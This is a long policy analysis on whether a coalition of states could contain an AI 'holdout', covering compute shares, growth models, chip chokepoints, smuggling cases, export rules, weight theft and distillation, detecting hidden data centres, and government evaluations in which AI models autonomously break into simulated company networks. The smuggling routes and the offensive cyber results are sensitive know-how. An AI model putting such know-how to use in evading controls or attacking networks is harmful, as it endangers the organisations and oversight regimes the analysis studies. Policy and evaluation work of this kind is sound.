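Comparing companies is harder because the leading developers rent most of their chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they use much of it for advertising, recommendations and outside customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the chips then in operation. The five developers with the most computing power, including OpenAI, probably had less than half between them.

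If OpenAI were the holdout, the rest of the world would therefore have six to nine times as much computing power as OpenAI. OpenAI's four closest competitors together would have only about two and a half times as much. A coalition of governments could make up the difference by taking chips from other uses, but it would have to decide to do so, build the teams to use them and accept the harm to everyone who relied on them.

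### How leads grow or shrink

These shares describe a single moment. Whether a lead lasts depends on how capability grows, and a simple model is

dx/dt = a·x^b

where x is an actor's capability, a is a constant and b measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. Dividing both sides by x gives a percentage growth rate of a·x^(b−1). If b is 1, everyone grows at the same percentage rate and a ninefold lead stays ninefold. If b is less than 1, the leader grows more slowly in percentage terms and the lead shrinks. If b is greater than 1, the leader grows faster and the lead widens.

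Suppose the coalition starts at 9 and the holdout at 1. If b is 2, the coalition grows tenfold while the holdout grows by 11%, so the coalition's lead widens to 81 to 1. If b is 0.5, the coalition grows only from 9 to 16 while the holdout grows from 1 to 4, so the lead shrinks to 4 to 1.

Nobody knows the value of b for AI research. It could exceed 1 if AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, and if that outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finds it credible that AI has begun to speed up algorithmic progress but hard to tell by how much, partly because most tests of AI research ability have a limited human baseline or none. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged very-high-effort code rose from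 about 2% to about 8% in a year. This suggests that AI is helping programmers, but more code doesn't necessarily mean better algorithms.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay that its author calls speculative, applies the same mathematics to whole economies. Once AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn output into more labor and labor into more output. The essay's charts use b = 2. Without trade, the largest economy would grow fastest and eventually produce more than 99% of world output. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

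Adding trade to the model favors majorities. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. But a lead in AI might provide that majority. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A coalition with most of the world economy could therefore lose its majority to a holdout that got far enough ahead in AI.

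The holdout could even be a company. Forethought imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories. If this capital doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. The author thought this unlikely because he expected that, soon after AI could do most human work, physical capital would take about a year to double. He later called faster doubling more plausible if AI software had first rapidly improved itself.

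Others can imitate technology that a leader has to discover, which can keep its lead from widening. Forethought considers this the strongest objection to the whole argument. For example, OpenAI made systems like its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce when it announced the model with a graph showing that performance improved with more computing at the time of use. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no humans would know the secrets. With a head start of years or perhaps months, the commenter thought, even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. If so, a coalition can't count on copying a holdout that has already automated its research.

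### How much the coalition can spend on safety

A widening lead helps the coalition only if the coalition keeps building. With nine times the holdout's inputs, it can divert eight-ninths of them, or 89%, to safety and still put as much into capability as the holdout does. But equal inputs don't preserve the ratio between the two sides' capabilities. Both sides make the same absolute progress, so a coalition that is already nine times as capable grows only a ninth as fast in percentage terms.

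Suppose that b is 2 and that only the capability not diverted to safety drives further growth:

dx/dt = a·((1 − s)·x)^b

where s is the share diverted. If s is 89%, the holdout catches up once it has grown from 1 to 10, by which time the coalition has grown only from 9 to 10. If the coalition had stopped completely, the holdout would have reached its level only about 1% sooner. Spending 11% of its inputs on capability would have bought the coalition almost no time.

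To keep its ninefold lead, the coalition can divert at most

s = 1 − 9^(−(b−1)/b)

This comes to 67% when b is 2, 52% when b is 1.5 and 18% when b is 1.1. When b is 1, any diversion erodes the coalition's lead, although a small one would erode it slowly. The stronger the case that the race is self-reinforcing, the more a coalition that stays in it can divert to safety. Safety work that also makes AI systems more useful would raise all these limits.

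### What happens if the coalition freezes

A coalition worried about losing control of AI may prefer to stop altogether. Its remaining lead is then easiest to measure in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If the holdout can't add hardware but its algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a ninefold gap closes in

T = ln 9 / ln g

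years. At 3× a year this is 2.0 years, and at 6× it is 1.2 years.

Several estimates are close to the lower of these rates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites research from 2024 that puts algorithmic progress at about 3× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches the same figure using the price of running AI models. The cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, or about 3 when counting only open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4×.

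Newer work suggests that progress may be faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability passes the benchmark's difficulty, so models that never took the same test can be compared. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. It also notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

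The lowest and highest estimates are far apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6× a year when the training data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures how quickly it becomes cheaper to reach an existing capability. It finds 16× or 60× a year, depending on how one averages the data, and its author expects about 20× over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

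| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Time for a ninefold gap to close |
|---|---|
| 1.6× (data and model size fixed) | 4.7 years |
| 3× (the most common estimate) | 2.0 years |
| 6× | 1.2 years |
| 20× (catching up with existing capabilities) | 9 months |
| 60× (the highest average for catching up) | 6 months |

The rate for catching up seems right for a holdout chasing a frozen coalition, since others have already reached the level it is aiming for. But all of these figures measure the progress of a whole field, in which thousands of researchers at competing companies publish results, change jobs and learn from one another's models. An isolated holdout would have a fraction of the field's researchers and computing power for experiments, and a frozen coalition would produce nothing new for it to copy. If the holdout's algorithms improved by 1.7× a year instead of 3×, which is half as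 fast on a logarithmic scale, it would need four years instead of two.

How fast a holdout improves also depends on the source of the improvement. Epoch AI suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. If so, a holdout cut off from others' data and models might improve much more slowly than the rest of the field. Automated research could instead help it keep up, because improving algorithms is mostly intellectual work that needs no new factories.

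Hardware can matter as much as algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. A holdout whose hardware grew that fast while its algorithms improved by 3× a year would close a ninefold gap in about 13 months. If the holdout can't get more chips, and the coalition freezes its algorithms but expands its own hardware by 2.5× a year, the holdout gains only 20% a year and needs about 12 years to catch up. If the holdout's algorithms improve by 6× a year instead, it needs about two and a half years. A coalition that stops research could therefore keep a lead for some time by continuing to buy chips, provided it could deny them to the holdout, but its members would then have more chips to race with if the agreement collapsed.

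### Why pooled capability is less than the sum of its parts

All these calculations treat the coalition's resources as a single pool. A holdout can put most of its chips into one training run, while a coalition may have its chips spread over hundreds of companies and thousands of products. The holdout could then train the most capable model in the world well before it matched the coalition's total effective compute.

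Coalition members would also duplicate much of each other's research. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models, from several competing companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units is only about four months of progress. Companies this close together have probably made many of the same discoveries separately. If nine such companies joined a coalition but kept working separately, each with the same resources as the holdout, none would have a systematic advantage over it.

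Merging them would speed up research, but by less than ninefold. In a report summarized in *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might be limited by how well they can divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. If, for illustration, the pace of research rose with the square root of the effort, nine times the effort would produce three times the pace.

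A coalition that decides slowly loses more ground the faster the technology improves. If it needs six months to agree to copy something the holdout is doing, a holdout improving at 3× a year gains a factor of 1.7 in the meantime. At 20× a year, the holdout gains a factor of 4.5, which is half of a ninefold lead.

Members may also be afraid to share what they know. Forethought describes a world of 100 people with equal resources, in which 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or unbreakable AI-based commitments might hold the larger bloc together. Without something like that, a member that expects to be among the 25 has good reason to keep its best models and algorithms to itself, even while the holdout is catching up.

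## Denying the holdout chips, models and researchers

A coalition that can't rely on outgrowing a holdout can instead try to deny it chips, models and researchers. Models and researchers are hard to withhold, because people can copy model files and researchers can move abroad. Chips are easier to withhold because they are physical objects that few companies can make, so most plans for denial start with them.

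### Who controls the chip supply chain

An input is a chokepoint if so few suppliers control it that they can withhold it. Design is the weakest chokepoint in the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, but AMD, Intel, Google and China's Huawei design them too. A holdout with good engineers could produce a usable design, but it would still need a factory able to make the chips.

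That factory would need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. MIRI writes, in an essay about countries that stay out of an agreement on superintelligence, that China is trying to replicate every stage of the supply chain but progressing slowly because the hardware is so complex.

Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for fabricating the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Most AI chips use versions of its five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

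The processors also need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep them busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate this market. China would struggle to replace these suppliers soon, as Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei implied.

A working chip needs all of these inputs, so a coalition can stop a holdout's production by withholding any one that the holdout can't replace. The Dutch government could cut off new extreme-ultraviolet machines by itself, while cutting off memory would take both South Korea and the United States. But a factory can keep using the machines it already has, so an embargo on equipment may take years to have much effect. An embargo on finished chips works sooner, because AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years.

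### An agreement built on chokepoints

To use these chokepoints against every possible holdout, the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would need the United States, China and the countries that control other parts of the supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, to take part. The United States and China would form its Executive Council, and either could veto a decision. Taiwan's disputed status need not prevent it from taking part. It isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it follows the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

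The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve in person any run above 10^22. It would cap further training of existing models at 10^23. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, and governments would have 120 days to register these clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24 if its chips worked with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, an assumption Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic.

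Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but not to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need American and Chinese consent, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. The Council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips so that nobody could stockpile them.

The agreement would ban research that makes training much more efficient, lets developers spread training across many small sites, or improves AI chips. Members and their citizens could not fund, host, teach or equip such research anywhere.

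Under MIRI's proposal, countries that joined would get access to the coalition's chips for approved uses, and poorer members would also get technical help and money toward monitoring costs. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and some raw materials, and members would ban imports of AI services from them.

If a country pursued superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. A member could act on credible evidence without waiting for the Council's approval, but it would have to say publicly what would make it stop, and the Council would review the action. A member that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment,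 and it would still face the same penalties afterwards.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this arrangement to a wartime alliance. Nonproliferation tries to keep a technology from spreading to dangerous actors, whereas this agreement would stop its own members from creating the technology. The essay argues that deterrence alone would fail because some powerful actors want the prize too much to be deterred. The confident risk-neutral holdout described earlier is such an actor. The essay's main examples, such as the alliance against Nazi Germany, concern enemies that had already gone to war, and it concedes that the threat from superintelligence may seem less clear.

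### Whether partial membership is enough

According to MIRI, the agreement could work if the United States, China and their close allies joined, even if many other countries refused. No country outside the coalition could then realistically produce state-of-the-art AI chips, and the chips already outside it would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Renting chips from a member wouldn't help a holdout train a prohibited model, because inspectors would monitor how the chips were used.

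MIRI concedes that the agreement has several weaknesses. Members must pay to monitor even harmless outsiders, which is hardest for small economies with little intelligence infrastructure. Companies outside the agreement can undercut those that pay to comply, which gives companies everywhere a reason to lobby against joining. Members can secretly move prohibited research to countries outside the agreement. A holdout may also race to finish its AI project if it thinks it can do so before anyone stops it. Other countries that have their own chips and doubt they can stop the project may abandon the agreement and join the race.

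The computing power needed for a given capability also keeps falling. If it falls 3× a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen unregistered H100s could then train it in a week. According to MIRI's essay, a holdout with few chips would probably need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. If isolation slowed progress to 1.7× a year, the same reduction would take nearly nine years.

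A breakthrough could shorten that period without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. This is one reason they would ban research as well as large training runs. The agreement's technical body could also tighten the computing limits immediately, for up to 30 days without the Council's approval.

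### Smuggled and rented chips

Recent attempts to keep chips from China show how an embargo can leak. *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that in August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers. The scheme involved 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers. If each server held the usual eight chips, and each chip were no faster than an H100, the servers could together perform 10^24 operations in 11 days.

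Other alleged schemes were larger. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes the arrest of a California company owner accused of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million. U.S. authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that allegedly helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, $2 billion would buy around 64,000 H100s, a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

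The Megaspeed case also shows how slowly enforcement can move. The Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times claim that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the department's permission to ship to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed says it obeys all laws. The Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026, but Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that they announced no charges against the company.

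A Chinese company could also rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. The Commerce Department restricted this in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under U.S. arms embargoes. Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

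The restriction also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to such companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the U.S. government sees a risk of diversion. American-owned recipients in those countries are exempt.

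The rule counts computing power as significant when it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H100 provides 15,840 units, so a restricted company can still rent about 758 H100s from one data center or a group of linked ones without triggering the license requirement. Those chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days. The U.S. rule therefore wouldn't enforce the proposed agreement's limit, though it would rule out much larger runs.

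The U.S. rule on rented chips restricts who may use them and relies on data centers to identify their customers. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would instead restrict what anyone may do with the chips, so a company from a nonmember country could still run permitted models under supervision. That would be more generous, but it would require inspectors inside the data centers.

Export controls also depend on political support in the countries that impose them. El País's *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed* reports that President Trump acknowledged a disagreement between his treasury and commerce secretaries over how strictly to limit China's use of chips in other countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will consider license applications case by case. The department could therefore enforce the rule strictly or let much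 of the trade continue.

A small importer would find large-scale smuggling harder than China does, because it has less money and less legitimate trade to hide shipments in. It also has fewer alternative sources if suppliers cooperate. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Belarus, Cuba, Iran and North Korea among the countries under U.S. arms embargoes, so the rental restrictions apply to small states as well as to China.

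Denial works best against this kind of holdout, but its value depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. A thousand smuggled H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 12 days, but would need more than three years for 10^26. An embargo that lets a thousand chips through could still prevent a very large training run.

MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world punishes a country that pursues a forbidden technology. But the punishment, which included sanctions, wasn't enough to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

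### A great power with its own chips

An embargo can slow a great power's chip industry, but the country keeps the chips it already has. If smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total, as Epoch AI's estimates imply, China has roughly two million H100-equivalents. Together, they could perform 10^27 operations, a thousand times the agreement's limit, in about six days. China couldn't easily use them all together because they are spread across many owners and sites, but it would need only a fraction of them to break the limit.

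Continued denial would keep China well behind in hardware for some years, since Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's. But an embargo gives Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips and the government a reason to subsidize them. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is aiming for 30% of the DRAM market by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. High-bandwidth memory is built from DRAM, so if that expansion gave Huawei enough suitable memory, the coalition would lose one of its best chokepoints. A great power can also retaliate, and China already restricts exports of rare earths.

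If the United States were the holdout, the coalition could withhold Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese fabrication and South Korean memory. The United States would keep Nvidia's designs, Micron's memory and the AI chips already on its territory, which provide most of the world's AI computing power. Those chips would stay useful for several years, so the embargo might come too late to stop a project already close to superintelligence.

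Washington could also put pressure on the coalition's own suppliers. Morrison Foerster notes that the United States has kept a rule that applies its export controls to certain foreign-made products anywhere in the world. The rule, which covers advanced chips made with American technology, helps Washington enforce an embargo on China, but Washington could also use it against its allies in a dispute.

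If the United States and China both join the agreement, as Scher and colleagues intend, inspectors could monitor factories in both countries, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The remaining danger is that one of the two leaves. The agreement would require it to give up its chips and equipment, but nobody could force a nuclear-armed country to comply without risking a war.

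To make leaving the agreement harder, Scher and colleagues suggest giving each side switches that could permanently disable the other's chips, or building chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. They cite an estimate that developing secure controls inside the chips would take two to five years. Each country would also have to accept that a rival could shut down much of its computing industry, and that might be harder to negotiate than the limits on training.

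### Models that nobody can recall

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model on their own chips without contacting its developer. A developer that has published the weights can remove them from its website but can't delete or disable other people's copies.

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and expect many of them to be publicly available. They describe DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published weights, as near the state of the art in August 2025. They also estimate that the nearest Chinese company was six months behind the United States. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the best public models probably weren't much further behind than that. If the gap has stayed similar, a freeze would leave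 every holdout with free models not much weaker than the coalition's own.

The chip limit that makes training impractically slow would barely restrict running a published model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Suppose the model performs 10^11 operations for each token, or fragment of a word, it produces. Sixteen H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed could generate 16,000 tokens a second. If each copy produced 20 tokens a second, the holdout could run 800 copies at once on a cluster small enough to escape registration.

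The holdout could use these copies to write software, search for security flaws or help with AI research. It could also train the model further. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^23 operations, the agreement's limit for modifying an older model, in about 73 days. Scher and colleagues warn that better prompting might also make an old model much more capable without further training.

MIRI responds that a country with few chips couldn't run advanced models at a competitive cost. That would matter to a company selling AI services, but a government running a secret project doesn't have to make a profit. Scher and colleagues thought that models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. METR's finding in 2026 that AI has credibly begun to speed up algorithmic progress makes this less reassuring. If published models became good enough to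 do dangerous research, limiting training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor how people used existing models.

A holdout can also copy models that their developers keep private. If it steals the weights, it gets the whole model without paying to train it. Distillation requires only ordinary access to a model. The holdout asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the original's abilities at a lower cost than discovering them independently. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could ban nonmembers from using its models over the internet. The holdout might still get the answers through a front company in a member country.

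Theft would probably help a small importer most, since it could never afford to train such a model itself. Its shortage of chips would still limit how many copies it could run. A great power could run more copies and use the stolen model to improve its own. A hidden project in a member state might not need to steal a model if the country's leading developer cooperated. The agreement also lets its technical body request copies of models above the monitoring threshold, so one theft from that body could expose several countries' work.

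If the coalition stops improving its models instead of racing, thieves can still steal the existing ones, but they won't have better ones to steal each month. MIRI's *The Coalition* similarly argues that nonproliferation would be very difficult to sustain while the most advanced models kept improving.

U.S. policy has moved away from controlling exports of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted exports of chips and certain model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the November 2026 regulations formally removed its category for model weights.

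### Researchers who can move

Developing frontier AI takes scarce expertise. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly track a group that small. But if even a few of these researchers moved to a country outside the agreement, they could help its AI program disproportionately.

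The proposed agreement would use penalties and incentives to discourage researchers from doing banned research. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked, and members could arrest people who conducted banned research abroad. Governments would also pay for jobs in safer fields. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, is a precedent. A researcher who reported a secret project could receive asylum.

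Denying chips, models and researchers would hurt a small importer most, because it probably has few AI specialists and couldn't make full use of foreign ones without chips. It would do little to stop a great power. If China were the holdout, it would already have the people it needed. The technical reports for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, three leading Chinese models, together list 544 contributors. Stopping foreign collaboration and publication might still slow China down, because it would have to make more discoveries itself.

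A member that cheated could reassign its researchers to a secret project. If dozens of well-known scientists suddenly stopped publishing or changed jobs, other countries might notice. A small team exploring a method that needed few chips would be much harder to find. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such an effort might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware.

### Finding a hidden project

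Large data centers are hard to conceal because they use so much power and produce so much heat. Scher and colleagues note that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home. Satellites can detect the waste heat and the transmission lines that supply a large site. A government could disguise a data center as an aluminum smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, so inspectors might have to visit smelters too.

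Smaller sites require different evidence. For each cluster, the table gives Scher and colleagues' estimate of how quickly it could reach the training limit, their deadline for registering it, and the most useful evidence for foreign inspectors.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Registration deadline | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
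| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

For every cluster size except the largest, the deadline falls at about the time a cluster that started training on the first day would reach the limit, which leaves almost no margin for delay. A country that hid 10,000 chips for a week could finish several prohibited runs, although the resulting models wouldn't necessarily be dangerous.

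Sales records should reveal most chips, because even secret government programs have usually bought theirs through commercial suppliers at some point. Smuggling weakens this method. If China joined the agreement, other members would want to know where its smuggled chips were, but they could not tell whether a missing chip was in a secret laboratory, had broken, or had gone to an unregistered company. Intelligence agencies would therefore have to start tracking chips before the agreement took effect.

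Members that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approved it unanimously, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. As long as the United States and China were the council's only members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and decide whether the refusal was meant to hide cheating or protect military secrets.

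## Whether the coalition's defenses can keep pace

A coalition can't count on finding or stopping every secret project, so it also needs defenses against any AI a holdout builds. The best evidence on how well these defenses might work comes from cybersecurity, because criminals already use AI to attack computer networks and governments regularly test new models' hacking skills.

### How well AI can break into networks

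The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, runs many of these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company and would take a human expert about 20 hours to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

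AISI then built Zero Energy, a range with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. It simulates a company that keeps its research network separate from its corporate and management networks. The model starts without login credentials and must gain administrative control of the research network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

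That last figure comes from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), which also gives reasons to interpret the result cautiously. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The network ran automated protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

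But most organizations aren't fully hardened. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

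AISI also estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long they would take an expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. That raised the implied growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used a similar method and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

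AISI's test is too easy to measure how fast the newest models are improving. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

### Why finding a flaw doesn't fix it

Defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws before attackers do. In the software-flaw model, a defender that found every flaw was safe, but in practice finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, then the software's maintainers have to write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and every organization that uses the software has to install it.

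Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and researchers its strongest models to search for flaws, shows how far the steps after discovery can fall behind. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard showed a total of 37,966 flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's register, which covers about a fifth of them, and found 5,276 distinct, validated flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, maintainers had publicly fixed only 217 of these, and another 4,866 had been reported by Anthropic but remained unfixed. If maintainers kept fixing about 31 a month, they would need 13 years to fix those 4,866.

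Much of the delay comes from a shortage of people to check the results. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. He examined 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

AI can do some of this checking. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a Microsoft tool that verified suspected flaws in the Linux operating system in 22 minutes on average, for $3.60 each. But a company also has to work out whether it runs the affected version, whether an attacker could reach it and who is responsible for fixing it. The SC Media commentary *AI ‘solved’ the wrong half of the vulnerability management lifecycle*, by a security specialist, argues that these questions were always the main obstacle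 and that AI has barely helped with them.

Installing a patch takes still more time. Times Leader cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in 2025, and reports that many organizations normally take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws. *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) similarly reports that many companies take weeks or months. The NCSC now advises patching within hours.

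Faster discovery makes slow patching more dangerous. An organization's average number of known but unpatched flaws equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the average time to patch them. In 2025, 48,185 flaws were published, according to *Navigating the 'new normal'*, a TechRadar article by the head of a security company. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the 2026 total passed 100,000 on November 13. The table assumes that 1% of published flaws affect a given company.

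| Average time to patch | Unpatched flaws at the 2025 rate | Unpatched flaws at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 79 | 189 |
| 30 days | 40 | 95 |
| 7 days | 9 | 22 |
| 6 hours | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A company that took 30 days to patch in 2025 would have to patch in less than 13 days in 2026 to be no more exposed than before. But rushing carries risks too, and Hendrix and Faler link rushed patches to outages that hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration within a week in November.

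Hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the security flaws found in the first half of 2026, according to a Google report cited by Times Leader. At that rate, a company with 95 unpatched flaws has about a 17% chance that hackers are exploiting at least one of them somewhere. But the rate may be low because attacks used to take so much work. If AI let attackers exploit 2% of flaws, the chance would be about 85%.

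Attacks are already becoming more common. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Recent attackers exploited old weaknesses, the NCSC told IBTimes UK (*DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*), but they did so faster, more persistently and at lower cost.

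A coalition is less protected than its share of AI capability suggests. With nine times the holdout's computing power, it might find most software flaws first, but it would still depend on volunteer maintainers to fix them and on millions of organizations that install patches at their own pace. Its governments could shorten the delay by paying for maintenance and requiring software to update automatically. They would have to do so before the attack, and old equipment that can't take updates would need replacing.

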